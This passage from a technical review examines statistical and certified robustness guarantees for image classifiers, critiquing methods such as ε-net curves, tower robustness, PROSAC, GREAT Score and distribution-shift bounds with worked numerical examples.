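Nineteen failures in 230 trials is a rate of about 8%, compared with the 1% that δ allows. Blohm and colleagues note that five of the six failed runs on the small MNIST network used the same set of validation images, and that failures on one CIFAR-10 network clustered similarly. Excluding such groups, they count five failures in 180 trials, or 2.8%, which they consider close to δ. But they chose which groups to exclude by looking at the failures, so 2.8% understates the failure rate. The clustering also suggests that the samples did not represent the test images well.

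### Noisy copies of 10,000 images

The theorem requires independent draws from the input distribution, but there aren't a million unused CIFAR-10 photographs to draw from. Blohm and colleagues instead held back a fifth of the training images, drew images at random from that fifth, and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/256 to every pixel. For CIFAR-10, they held back 10,000 photographs, so each run used about 99 noisy copies of each.

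The guarantee applies to the distribution that produced these samples, which is noisy versions of 10,000 particular photographs. The evaluator has only 10,000 independent draws from photographs in general, so for that distribution the same formula gives an ε of about 0.7% instead of 0.01%. With p_min at 1%, the limit on the share of counterexamples among the most confident inputs rises from 1% to 72%.

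The test results confirm the mismatch. A new input from the sampled distribution is no more likely to fall below a given step of the curve than any one of the 989,534 sampled inputs was to set that step, so the chance is at most about 1 in 989,534. For a curve with three steps, we should expect an average of about 0.03 of an image to fall below it in a test set of 10,000. In the worst run for one CIFAR-10 network with a three-step curve, eight images fell below it. Blohm and colleagues also prove a version of the theorem for samples from a shifted distribution, but it requires a known limit on the size of the shift.

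### An attack as the local check

An attack can overstate a radius but not understate it, because it finds some input with a different prediction, and a nearer one may exist. In the worked example, an attack that changes only the first coordinate, a, moves the point (0.6, 0.3) to the boundary at (0.15, 0.3). This gives a radius of 0.45, although the true radius is 0.3.

The theorem uses the radius from whatever check the evaluator supplies. If the check is PGD, the theorem implies that PGD would succeed below the curve's radius for fewer than 1% of confident inputs. A stronger attack might succeed for many more. The comparison with test images can't show whether one would, because Blohm and colleagues measured the test images' radii with the same attack.

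A sound verifier avoids the problem because it may underestimate a radius but never overestimates one. But all the repeated runs with a verifier were on MNIST, with fewer samples and a limit of 5%. For the CIFAR-10 networks, including the largest one, the guarantee depends on PGD. The sample size doesn't grow with the network, but a million sound local checks are still infeasible for many large networks.

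*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes a way to reduce this computation during use. It calibrates a fast substitute to imitate a slow certificate, and it controls the probability that the substitute accepts an input that isn't robust. This guarantee is also an average over future inputs, so it doesn't establish that any particular input is robust, and it doesn't relate confidence to radius as the curve does.

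### Worst-case and average-case checks

A verifier determines whether any change within the region alters the prediction, while an average-case check measures how many changes do. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) defines local probabilistic robustness using a distribution of random changes around the input, and recommends it for settings where errors come from noise rather than an attacker.

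The two checks can give opposite results. Suppose a classifier adds up the 784 pixel values of an image with equal weights, and an image's score is 100ρ above the boundary, where ρ is the largest allowed change to any pixel. If every pixel changes by an independent random amount between −ρ and ρ, the changes mostly cancel, and the sum typically moves by about 16ρ. A random change crosses the boundary about 3 times in 10 billion. An attacker who lowers all the pixels together can move the sum by 784ρ, so lowering each pixel by 13% of ρ is enough to cross the boundary.

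Some researchers require robustness to all but a small share of changes, partly because this can require less training data. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) constructs a learning problem in which robustness to every change requires a training sample that grows in proportion to a parameter m. If the classifier may fail on a small share of changes, the necessary sample size no longer depends on m. This helps with training but doesn't make the remaining changes any harder for an attacker to find.

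### Cumulative robustness curves

*Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) applies an average-case check to the region of each sampled input. An input passes if at most a share t of random changes within its region violate robustness. The cumulative robustness curve, R(t), is the probability that a random input passes at a given t.

They estimate R(t) using PAC ("probably approximately correct") verification, which requires the estimate to lie within a chosen margin of the true value with high probability. Unlike the ε-net method, this allows failures in the sample, but the number of samples grows with the inverse square of the margin. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, a margin of one percentage point at 99% confidence requires about 26,500 samples, and a margin of 0.01 points requires about 265 million.

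Very small values of t cause a second difficulty. An evaluator can't check whether violations make up more than one in 10 billion changes just by trying random ones. Li, Zhao and colleagues use multilevel splitting, which approaches a violation in stages. The method starts with a set of random changes, keeps those that bring the network closest to a different prediction, and makes new variations of them. It repeats this until some variations change the prediction. Multiplying the shares kept at each stage gives the probability of a violation.

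Splitting is slow, so they applied it to 60 inputs and used a regression to estimate the probability of violation for the other 740. For each of these, they tried 200 random changes and recorded how much the gap between class scores varied. The regression estimates the probability from this variation. It assumes the gap is roughly normally distributed, an assumption they found more accurate for smaller regions.

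Their test network recognises handwritten characters from 50 classes. The results were:

| Tolerated share of changes, t | Inputs that pass |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 95.0% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 86.4% |
| 1 in a million billion | 73.5% |

The share keeps falling as the tolerance shrinks, and we can't tell from these figures what it would be at zero, the tolerance a certificate requires. The figures are also less precise than a formal guarantee would suggest. With 800 inputs, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of about 5.8 percentage points at 99% confidence, not counting any error in the regression.

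Li, Zhao and colleagues solve the shortage of inputs by generating them with a probabilistic program, which builds each new character through a series of random choices fitted to real examples. The program can supply as many independent characters as the evaluator wants, so the samples meet the theory's assumptions exactly. The guarantee applies to the program's characters, and to human handwriting only to the extent that the program imitates it. A comparable program for photographs would be much harder to write.

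### Tower robustness

*Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) measures robustness by a single probability, called tower robustness after the tower law for averages of averages. It is the probability that, when an input is drawn at random and then a point is drawn at random from the region around it, the classifier gives that point the input's true label.

Certified robust accuracy is a lower bound on tower robustness, because the classifier gives the right label throughout the region around each correctly classified, certified input. But tower robustness can be much higher. If 60% of inputs are correctly classified and certified, and the classifier gives the right label to 90% of the points around the other inputs, certified robust accuracy is 60% and tower robustness is 96%.

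To obtain a lower bound without a verifier, Mu and Lim test each region with random points. An image passes if a statistical test with error rate α concludes that at most a share τ of its region gets a wrong label. If a share P of images passes, tower robustness is at least

(1 − τ)(P − α)/(1 + α).

At the default setting of 10% for both τ and α, the guarantee can't exceed 73.6% even if every image passes, so a higher guarantee needs stricter settings. The formula also treats P as known, although P is estimated from 10,000 test images and has a margin of error of up to one percentage point.

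Tower robustness is the classifier's ordinary accuracy on randomly perturbed inputs, as Mu and Lim explain. An evaluator can therefore estimate it more simply by perturbing each test image once, counting the correct answers and computing a binomial interval.

On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, the best network had a lower bound of more than 90.6%. It had been trained to be robust to most changes. A network trained for worst-case certificates had one of the lowest bounds, even when Mu and Lim counted its certificates too. Switching from one kind of check to the other can therefore reverse a ranking of networks.

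### Testing against one attack

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PROSAC*, return to deliberate attacks but test a network against only one named attack. They measure how often it turns a correct prediction into a wrong one. They call a network safe if this rate is below a limit for every setting of the attack, such as its step size or number of steps. The test has at most a 5% chance of declaring an unsafe network safe.

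In Feng and colleagues' experiments, the limit was 10% and the sample was 1,000 ImageNet images. A network passed only if the attack succeeded on at most about 80 of them. Testing many settings needs no correction here, because the network has to pass at all of them. An unsafe network would have to pass at the setting that harms it most, and the chance of that is at most 5%. Trying every setting takes too long, so they search for the most harmful one with an optimization method and tighten the test to allow for the method's errors.

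They suggest that the method could help companies meet the robustness requirements of the EU's AI Act. It gives a true statement about a whole distribution of inputs, for any network, with few samples. But the statement and its 95% confidence level cover only the named attack with the listed settings, so the network may still fail under other attacks.

### GREAT Score

Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, aim to estimate the average certified radius over a whole distribution, using images from a generative model. The model receives a class and produces an image of it, so each image comes with a label. If the classifier's outputs lie between 0 and 1, the score of an image is

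√(π/2) · (output for the true class − highest other output),

or zero if the prediction is wrong. The GREAT Score is the mean over all generated images. It requires one run of the classifier per image and no access to its weights, so Li, Chen and Ho could apply it to commercial face recognition services.

Each image's score is presented as a certified Euclidean radius, but the worked example contradicts this. With class scores 2a − b and 0, softmax gives class A an output of 0.71 and class B 0.29 at (0.6, 0.3). The formula gives a radius of 0.53, but the boundary is 0.40 away. Multiplying both class scores by 100 changes no prediction but raises the formula's radius to 1.25, although no point of the square is more than 0.9 from the boundary. The formula would be correct for outputs averaged over Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, because this averaging limits how quickly the outputs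 can change. An ordinary network's outputs have no such limit.

In practice, the GREAT Score therefore measures confidence in correct answers. It can still help rank networks. For 17 robustly trained CIFAR-10 networks, its ranking had a correlation of 0.66 with the ranking by accuracy under attack. The correlation was 0.90 after Li, Chen and Ho rescaled the networks' outputs to match attack results.

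The sample was also small for a formal guarantee. Li, Chen and Ho prove a bound on the sampling error, but for their 500 images the bound is 0.80 at 95% confidence, on a scale with a maximum of 1.25. Hoeffding's inequality gives a tighter bound of 0.08 for the same images.

The results also provide a check on the generative model. All 17 networks were more accurate under attack on the generated images than on the real test images, by between 5 and 14 points. These gaps exceed the sampling error on 500 images, which is about 3 points, so the generated images were easier to classify robustly, and generating more of them can't correct that bias.

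### Which guarantees include correctness

The five methods differ in whether a robustly wrong input counts against the classifier:

| Method | Check in each region | Source of inputs | Wrong predictions count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-net curve | Worst case, by attack or verifier | Noisy copies of held-out images | No |
| Cumulative robustness curve | Share of random changes | Probabilistic program | Optional, but not in the main experiment |
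| Tower robustness | Share of random changes | Test images | Yes |
| PROSAC | One named attack | Test images | No |
| GREAT Score | None, only the outputs at the center | Generative model | Yes |

PROSAC counts only correct predictions that the attack changes, so a classifier that is wrong on every input has a risk of zero and passes. Any classifier with an accuracy clearly below 10% also passes, because it has too few correct predictions for the attack to change. The ε-net method doesn't use labels, so a classifier that always outputs "cat" gets a perfect curve.

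In theory, the ε-net method can easily account for correctness too if an evaluator with labeled samples sets the radius of every misclassified input to zero. The theorem holds for any two numbers attached to each input, so it still applies, and it now bounds the share of inputs on which the network is confident but either wrong or fragile.

The curve always takes the smallest radius in the sample, so one confident mistake among a million samples would set it to zero at that confidence and at every lower one. An evaluator who wants to tolerate some mistakes needs an ε-approximation, a sample in which the share of points in every corner is within ε of that corner's true probability. The number of samples required grows with 1/ε², as in PAC verification, so a guarantee that includes correctness would hold only for a much larger ε.

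## When the inputs in use differ from the test sample

A certificate for one photograph is valid wherever the photograph came from. But certified robust accuracy, the zero-failure bound and the curve of Blohm and colleagues are based on many certificates, and they all assume that the inputs in use are independent draws from the distribution that supplied the test inputs. That assumption fails if a hospital replaces its scanner or a carmaker starts selling in a foggy country, and the classifier may then succeed on a different share of inputs.

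### Total variation distance

One way to limit the damage is to limit how far the two distributions can disagree about any single event. Let D be the tested distribution and D′ the one met in use. The total variation distance between them is

TV(D, D′) = the largest value of |P_D(S) − P_D′(S)| over all sets S of labelled inputs.

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no inputs.

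Population robust accuracy is the probability of the set of labelled inputs that a classifier gets right with a constant prediction throughout the region. Because it is the probability of a set, it can change by at most TV(D, D′) between the two distributions. For the smoothed ImageNet classifier that succeeded on 49% of 500 photographs, the lower end of the 95% interval was 44.5%. If the total variation distance is at most 0.05, the lower bound on robust accuracy for the inputs in use is 39.5%.

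This loss is a fixed number of percentage points, so it matters most for claims about rare failures. No failures in 10,000 tests implies a failure rate below about 3 in 10,000. A distance of 0.001 adds 10 in 10,000 to that bound, more than quadrupling it. The same distance changes a robust accuracy of 60% by only 0.1 percentage points.

The distance is easy to bound when the new input distribution is a known mixture. If 95% of inputs still come from the tested distribution and 5% come from a new camera, the distance is at most 0.05. A robust accuracy of 60% could then fall to 57% if the classifier fails on every new photograph, or rise to 62% if it is robustly correct on all of them.

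### The shift theorem

Blohm and colleagues prove a version of their ε-net theorem for samples from a different distribution. Let Λ be the total variation distance between the sampled distribution and the one in use. If the sample contains no input with confidence of at least κ and a radius below ρ, the share of such inputs among the confident ones in use is less than

(ε + Λ)/(p_min − Λ).

Without a shift, the limit is ε/p_min. A shift affects the limit twice because it can make fragile, confident inputs more common by up to Λ and confident inputs as a whole rarer by up to Λ.

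With their settings of ε = 0.0001 and p_min = 0.01, a distance of 0.001 raises the limit from 1% to 0.0011/0.009, or about 12%. The table compares this with a lower confidence threshold that 40% of inputs reach:

| Distance Λ | Limit if 1% of inputs are confident | Limit if 40% are confident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.03% |
| 0.0001 | 2.0% | 0.05% |
| 0.001 | 12.2% | 0.28% |
| 0.005 | over 100% | 1.3% |

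Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 inputs are confident and 10 of those are fragile. A distance of 0.001 allows 100 of the 100,000 inputs to change. In the worst case, 100 confident, robust inputs are replaced with confident, fragile ones, so 110 of the 1,000 confident inputs, or 11%, are fragile. This is slightly below the theorem's 12.2%, because the same 100 changes can't both add 100 fragile inputs and reduce the number of confident inputs to 900.

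### Why the distance is seldom known for images

To use either bound, an evaluator needs an upper limit on the distance, and samples of photographs don't provide one. Two test sets from the same source usually share no images, so directly comparing image frequencies would give a distance of 1. An evaluator can get a lower limit by training a program to tell old photographs from new ones. If it labels 60% of the new photographs and 50% of the old ones as "new", the distance is at least about 0.1. An upper limit would have to hold for every possible set of images, including sets that no program has been trained to recognise.

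Total variation distance can also be large when the change is harmless. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) point out in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* that it reaches its maximum of 1 whenever two distributions have no inputs in common. Suppose a new camera rounds every brightness value to the nearest even number. No value moves by more than one step out of 255, so nobody could see the difference. But almost no photograph from the old camera has only even values, so the distance is practically 1 and the bound on robust accuracy is useless.

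The experiments of Blohm and colleagues have the same problem. The Gaussian noise in their samples almost never produces an image whose values all fall on the 256 recorded brightness levels, so the distance between the pixel distributions of their samples and real photographs is practically 1. Their theorem needs only the distance between the two distributions of radius and confidence, which can be much smaller. An evaluator could estimate that distance by measuring radii for inputs met in use, but could also draw a new curve directly from those radii.

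### Changes in the mix of inputs and in their labels

*Available Guardrails* (2026) reports how a change in the mix of inputs affects another sample-based guarantee. For systems that answer only when they are sure enough, this guarantee limits how often their answers are wrong. One test used CLINC, a collection of requests to a virtual assistant. Requests outside the assistant's scope made up 6.25% of the evaluation pool but 18.18% of the official test set. If the pool and the test set differ in no other way, the total variation distance between them is at most about 0.12.

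When such requests made up 30% of the traffic, only 75.3% of the answers given under the old rule were right. Reweighting the evaluation data to match the new mixture brought this back to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests.

Reweighting can't help if the inputs stay the same and their correct answers change. At a severity of 5%, recalibrating on freshly labelled data restored the accuracy of the system's answers to 91.3%, but the system answered about half as many requests. At 10%, the recalibrated system refused every request. Two streams of photographs can be identical while the share of correct predictions differs, so both distributions in the definition of total variation have to include the labels.

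### Certified radii on corrupted images

Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, measured how certificates from randomized smoothing change when photographs deteriorate. They used standard collections of altered test images, with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. For each collection they computed the average certified radius, counting misclassified images as zero. The noise level was 0.25 for the two CIFAR collections and 0.5 for ImageNet:

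| Images | Training | Unaltered | Noise, pixelation, JPEG | Blur, distortion | Weather, brightness, contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Noisy images | 0.461 | 0.435 | 0.353 | 0.301 |
| CIFAR-10 | FourierMix | 0.535 | 0.521 | 0.473 | 0.384 |
| CIFAR-100 | Noisy images | 0.238 | 0.208 | 0.182 | 0.131 |
| ImageNet | Noisy images | 0.600 | 0.385 | 0.228 | 0.155 |
| ImageNet | FourierMix | 0.750 | 0.567 | 0.387 | 0.239 |

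Averaged over all 15 corruptions, the certified radius after ordinary training fell by 21% on CIFAR-10, from 0.461 to 0.363, and by 57% on ImageNet, from 0.600 to 0.256. Users should therefore expect much smaller radii in fog than those measured on clear photographs.

Sun, Mehra and colleagues attribute the pattern to the noise used in training. Random noise varies from pixel to pixel, so a network trained on it learns to ignore fine-grained changes. Fog and changes in contrast vary gradually across the whole image, and the network was not trained on them. To test this explanation, they added regular wave patterns of a fixed Euclidean size to clean CIFAR-10 images. Coarse patterns reduced the average radius to below 0.3 for all three training methods tested, while the radius stayed high for fine patterns.

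The proposed remedy, FourierMix, alters training images with both coarse and fine patterns and penalises the network for changing its predictions. The radii rose on every kind of image in the table, but on ImageNet the average radius over all corruptions was still 47% below that for unaltered photographs. Much of the gain on ImageNet came from the penalty, since ordinary noise training with a similar penalty averaged 0.395, against 0.397 for FourierMix.

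Because these are averages, a drop from 0.600 to 0.256 could mean that the classifier gets many more images wrong, that its radii shrink on images it still gets right, or both.

Results for one set of corruptions also transfer poorly to another, so a developer who uses one set to choose a training method may choose the wrong one for the other. On the standard CIFAR-10 corruptions, a training method called AutoAugment had a slightly higher average radius than ordinary noise training (0.372 against 0.363), but on a second collection of ten different corruptions, its average radius was slightly lower (0.304 against 0.314).

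### Stability as a guide to accuracy after a shift

On ordinary test images, stable predictions are right more often than unstable ones. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tested whether stability also helps to identify mistakes after a shift, using an uncertified score for how consistent a prediction stays when the image changes slightly. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, this score detected errors less well than the network's own confidence (0.737 against 0.815).

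On images with added noise, a combination of the two gained only 0.009 when fitted to clean images, but 0.067 when its training data also included other kinds of noise. To get the larger gain, the developer needs labelled examples of a similar shift in advance.

The same paper compared 13 networks. Ranking them by accuracy on clean images gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy on corruptions held back from the analysis, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Consistency on clean images added almost nothing to the ranking once accuracy was taken into account. It did correlate with how much better or worse a network did than its clean accuracy predicted (0.79), so stability has some bearing on performance under shift. The consistency scores measure average stability under a few alterations, and certified radii might behave differently.

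### Certificates for an expected kind of change

An engineer who knows which kind of change to expect can build the certified region around it. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) includes a benchmark of this kind for MNIST digits. A generative model takes a digit and a short list of numbers and returns a slanted version of the digit. The verifier treats this model and the classifier as one network and tries to prove that every list of numbers within a given region leads to the correct label, however many pixels change.

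*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports how many images a verifier could certify under a slanting transformation. The verifier had up to 20 minutes for each of the first 100 correctly classified test images. It certified 76 of them when the change was limited to 0.1. When the limit was 0.2, it certified four, though it may have run out of time on some of the others.

These proofs cover only changes that the generative model can produce. They don't apply to real handwriting that slants in a way the generative model never learned.

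### Distributions within a limited distance

The harmless change to even brightness values shows why a useful measure of shift should depend on how far inputs move, as Wasserstein distance does. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that inputs must move to turn one distribution into the other. A common version averages the squared distance instead. For the camera with even values, the Wasserstein distance is small because every image moves only slightly.

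Pointwise certificates already give a guarantee for such shifts. If every input moves by less than r and keeps its label, each correct prediction with a certificate of radius r stays correct, so accuracy in use is at least the certified robust accuracy at r. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 photograph by one step moves it a Euclidean distance of 55/255. The CIFAR-10 network of Hu and colleagues had a certified robust accuracy of 68.6% at the larger radius of 72/255. Its accuracy on images from the even-value camera is therefore at least 68.6%, apart from sampling error, even though the total variation distance is practically 1.

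The argument extends to shifts with a limited average. If inputs move by w on average, at most a share w/r of them can move by r or more. Accuracy in use is then at least the certified robust accuracy at r minus w/r. For the same network, this gives:

| Average distance moved | Using radius 36/255 | Using radius 72/255 | Using radius 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74.6% | 65.1% | 53.4% |
| 0.05 | 46.3% | 50.9% | 44.0% |
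| 0.1 | 10.9% | 33.2% | 32.2% |

All three columns give valid lower bounds on ordinary accuracy on the shifted inputs, so an evaluator can take the highest figure in each row. To bound robust accuracy at radius s on those inputs, the evaluator would have to start with certificates of radius r + s.

#### Worst-case loss

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, address such shifts during training. They limit the average loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, over every distribution within a Wasserstein distance ρ of the original. Searching all these distributions directly is impractical, so they give movement a price γ per unit of cost. For each input z₀, the most harmful move has the value

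φ(z₀) = the largest value of [loss at z − γ · cost of moving from z₀ to z].

For any γ, the worst average loss is at most γρ plus the average of φ, and the best choice of γ makes the two equal.

Suppose the loss rises by 1 for every unit an input moves in some direction, and the penalty for moving it is γ times the squared distance. The most harmful move then has length 1/(2γ) and adds 1/(4γ) to the loss after subtracting the penalty. The bound is the original average loss plus γρ + 1/(4γ). It is smallest when γ = 1/(2√ρ), where it equals the original average loss plus √ρ. For ρ = 0.01 the increase is 0.1, exactly the result of moving every input by 0.1 in that direction.

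In a deep network, φ is hard to compute because the most harmful move could be anywhere. Sinha and colleagues solve this by requiring a smooth loss, one whose slope changes at a limited rate. If γ is large enough relative to that rate, the function inside φ has only one peak, and simple hill-climbing finds it. But a large γ corresponds to a small ρ, so the method gives only small to moderate robustness. Networks with ReLU units don't have a smooth loss, so Sinha and colleagues recommend smooth units instead.

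The result concerns loss, so an evaluator has to convert it to accuracy. With the usual logarithmic loss, every misclassified input has a loss of at least ln 2, or about 0.69, because the network assigns the true class a probability of at most one half. A worst-case average loss of 0.35 therefore guarantees only that the error rate is at most about 50%.

#### Accuracy on noisy copies

Kumar and colleagues limit accuracy directly, for any underlying network. Their classifier adds random noise to each input once and classifies the result. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, moving an input by a distance d changes the distribution of its noisy copies by a total variation of at most

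ψ(d) = 2Φ(d/(2σ)) − 1.

When an input moves by a distance d, the probability of a correct answer on it changes by at most ψ(d). Because ψ rises ever more slowly as d grows, the average of ψ over all inputs is at most ψ of the average distance. If the Wasserstein distance between the two input distributions is w, accuracy changes by at most ψ(w).

With σ = 0.5 and w = 0.1, the loss is at most 8.0 percentage points. Certifying the whole distribution takes about 25 seconds on one graphics processor for 100,000 samples, because each sample needs only one run of the network. But the guarantee starts from accuracy on noisy copies, which is often lower than accuracy on clean images. It also doesn't show that any individual prediction is stable.

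Ordinary changes in lighting quickly exceed these limits. Brightening every value of a CIFAR-10 photograph by a single step moves it by 0.217, and at σ = 0.5 the guarantee for that distance means accuracy could fall by 17 percentage points. Kumar and colleagues therefore also measure distance by the settings of a transformation. For colour shifts, the settings are the factors that multiply the red, green and blue values, and the classifier randomises those factors instead of adding noise to pixels. One version keeps a single randomly chosen colour channel and rescales it to a fixed maximum. This removes any factor the shift applied, so the certified accuracy is 87.1% for colour shifts of every size.

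Under this measure, two images are infinitely far apart if no colour shift turns one into the other. The 87.1% figure therefore does not apply to fog or a new camera angle. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their distances may not suit changes such as those in weather patterns.

#### Assumptions about labels and size

Both methods usually treat a change of label as an infinite distance, so they cover only shifts in which each moved input keeps its label. They also need a limit on how far inputs move, which can't be determined from the test sample for a shift that hasn't happened yet.

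*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) shows what happens when another kind of guarantee leaves out such a limit. Conformal prediction returns a set of labels that contains the true one at a stated rate. The paper's experiments calibrated this rate on 1,000 clean ImageNet photographs and tested it on corrupted versions of 49,000 others. The standard method, which doesn't allow for shift, fell short of the stated rate throughout. Methods that allow for shift included the true label more often, but they also got worse as the corruptions became more severe.

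### Attackers who choose the starting input

Population robust accuracy measures accuracy against an attacker who receives a random input and then alters it. The attacker in Kumar and colleagues' analysis has more freedom, because only the average size of the alterations is limited. This attacker can leave an image unchanged if it is hard to attack or already misclassified, and alter others more. Neither attacker can choose which original images it receives.

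An attacker who can choose among even a few originals may succeed much more often. Suppose a classifier has a population robust accuracy of 81.7%, so an attacker with one random photograph can get a wrong answer at most 18.3% of the time. With five independent photographs to choose from, the attacker fails only if the classifier is right and robust on all five. The probability of that is 0.817⁵, or about 36%, so the attacker may succeed 64% of the time. With 20 photographs, the figure is 98%.

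An attacker who can choose any input needs only one photograph that the classifier already gets wrong, and can submit it repeatedly. The total variation distance between the tested distribution and this stream of copies is practically 1, so neither a larger test set nor the bounds above can guarantee a low error rate on the attacker's inputs.

Overall robust accuracy can stay high even if the network fails on every input from attackers. When attackers supply 1% of inputs and the rest follow the tested distribution, robust accuracy falls by at most one percentage point. If that 1% contains all the fraudulent cheques a bank receives, the bank needs to know the network's accuracy on the attackers' inputs alone.

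If an attacker chooses the starting input, global robustness or a rule that rejects every uncertified input still limits how the prediction can change near it. But the prediction at that input may already be wrong.

### Weighting errors by how often inputs occur

When the mix of inputs changes in a known way, an evaluator can reuse test results by giving them new weights. The method that Zhao, Huang and colleagues describe in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* divides the input space into small cells. It then calculates the probability of a wrong prediction in use as

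λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ.

Here Opᵢ is the probability that an input in use falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the classifier's error rate within that cell. The probabilities Opᵢ make up the operational profile, the software engineering term for how people will use a program.

Suppose a classifier of road signs has only three cells, and its operator plans first for summer and then for winter:

| Cell | Error rate | Share in summer | Added error | Share in winter | Added error |
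|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 0.1% | 70% | 0.07% | 50% | 0.05% |
| Dusk | 1% | 25% | 0.25% | 30% | 0.30% |
| Night | 20% | 5% | 1.00% | 20% | 4.00% |
| Total | | 100% | 1.32% | 100% | 4.35% |

The error rate more than triples although the classifier hasn't changed. The total variation distance between the two seasons is 0.20, so the general bound would allow an error rate of up to 21.3%. The error rates for individual cells give a much more precise estimate because they show where the errors occur. But the estimate is reliable only if night-time inputs in winter resemble those in summer, since it reuses the 20% error rate measured on summer nights.

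#### Estimating the cells

In practice, cells have to be far smaller than "night", because the method requires every input in a cell to have the same true label. It therefore makes the cells smaller than its estimate of the separation between classes. For points in a unit square, Zhao, Huang and colleagues used a grid of 250 by 250 cells. They estimated how often inputs fall in each cell by spreading each data point's probability smoothly over the area around it, and estimated the cell's error rate by testing random points within it.

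Many cells contain no labelled data. The method gives each of these cells the label that the classifier predicts most often there, assuming that the classifier does better than chance in every cell. If the classifier robustly predicts the same wrong label throughout an empty cell, the method records an error rate of zero there and misses the failure.

The method also assumes that:

- the data are a random sample of the inputs in use;
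- inputs within a cell are evenly spread;
- the estimates for different cells are independent of one another.

The last assumption can't hold exactly, because the shares of all cells must add up to 100%. Zhao, Huang and colleagues call it hard to justify but use it to keep the uncertainty calculation manageable. They also note that developers often collect equal numbers of examples from each class, and such data don't represent the inputs in use. An operator could instead use unlabelled records from earlier operation.

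Their results were as follows:

| Data | Test error | Estimated error in use |
|---|---|---|
| Points from a Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Artificial points, sparse | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Artificial points, dense | 0.79% | 0.52% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.44% |

If the test points are a random sample of the inputs in use, the test error estimates the same probability as the method. For the sparse points, the test error is almost ten times the method's estimate, and the method's upper confidence bound is only 0.83%. The paper interprets the low estimates as evidence of a robust network. Another likely reason for them is that empty cells are labelled with the network's own predictions, which would make the estimates too low.

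Images would need far too many cells, so the team first compressed each image to 8 numbers for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10. They divided this smaller space into cells and tested only the most common, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 cells took nearly seven seconds each, about 43 hours in total. The team tested altered images around samples from each cell, which may explain why the estimates exceed the test error. They gave no uncertainty for either estimate.

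Zhao, Huang and colleagues suggest that certificates could replace random testing within a cell. A verifier would prove the prediction correct in part of the cell, and the evaluator would count the rest as errors. This works in two dimensions, but in 784 dimensions even a certified box that spans 99% of the cell's width in every direction fills less than 0.1% of the cell. If inputs are spread evenly across the cell, the evaluator would then count more than 99.9% of them as errors.

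### The operating domain in international standards

ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), an international standard on proofs of robustness, states that local guarantees "do not extend to other samples in the dataset". According to the standard, engineers can state global properties more easily when each input value has a meaning, as in aircraft collision-avoidance systems. A limit on an aircraft's speed is easy to write down, but a limit on one pixel does little to separate photographs from noise.

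The standard calls for describing the domain, the set of possible inputs, by attributes of the environment. Its example for face recognition includes faces of at least 40 by 40 pixels, with more than 70% of the face typically visible. According to the standard, statistical analysis can demonstrate that a system maintains its performance under varying conditions, but proving it requires formal analysis. ISO/IEC's draft of part 3, on statistical methods, describes these methods as a complement that can explore varying conditions more widely than local proofs.

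A domain limits which inputs are included but doesn't specify how often each kind occurs. Suppose most faces in a test set are 200 pixels wide, while most faces in use are 45 pixels wide. Certified robust accuracy on the test set may then be a poor estimate for the faces in use, even though both sets lie within the domain. An operator who records the size of each face in use can detect this difference without labels, and can then test the classifier on smaller faces.
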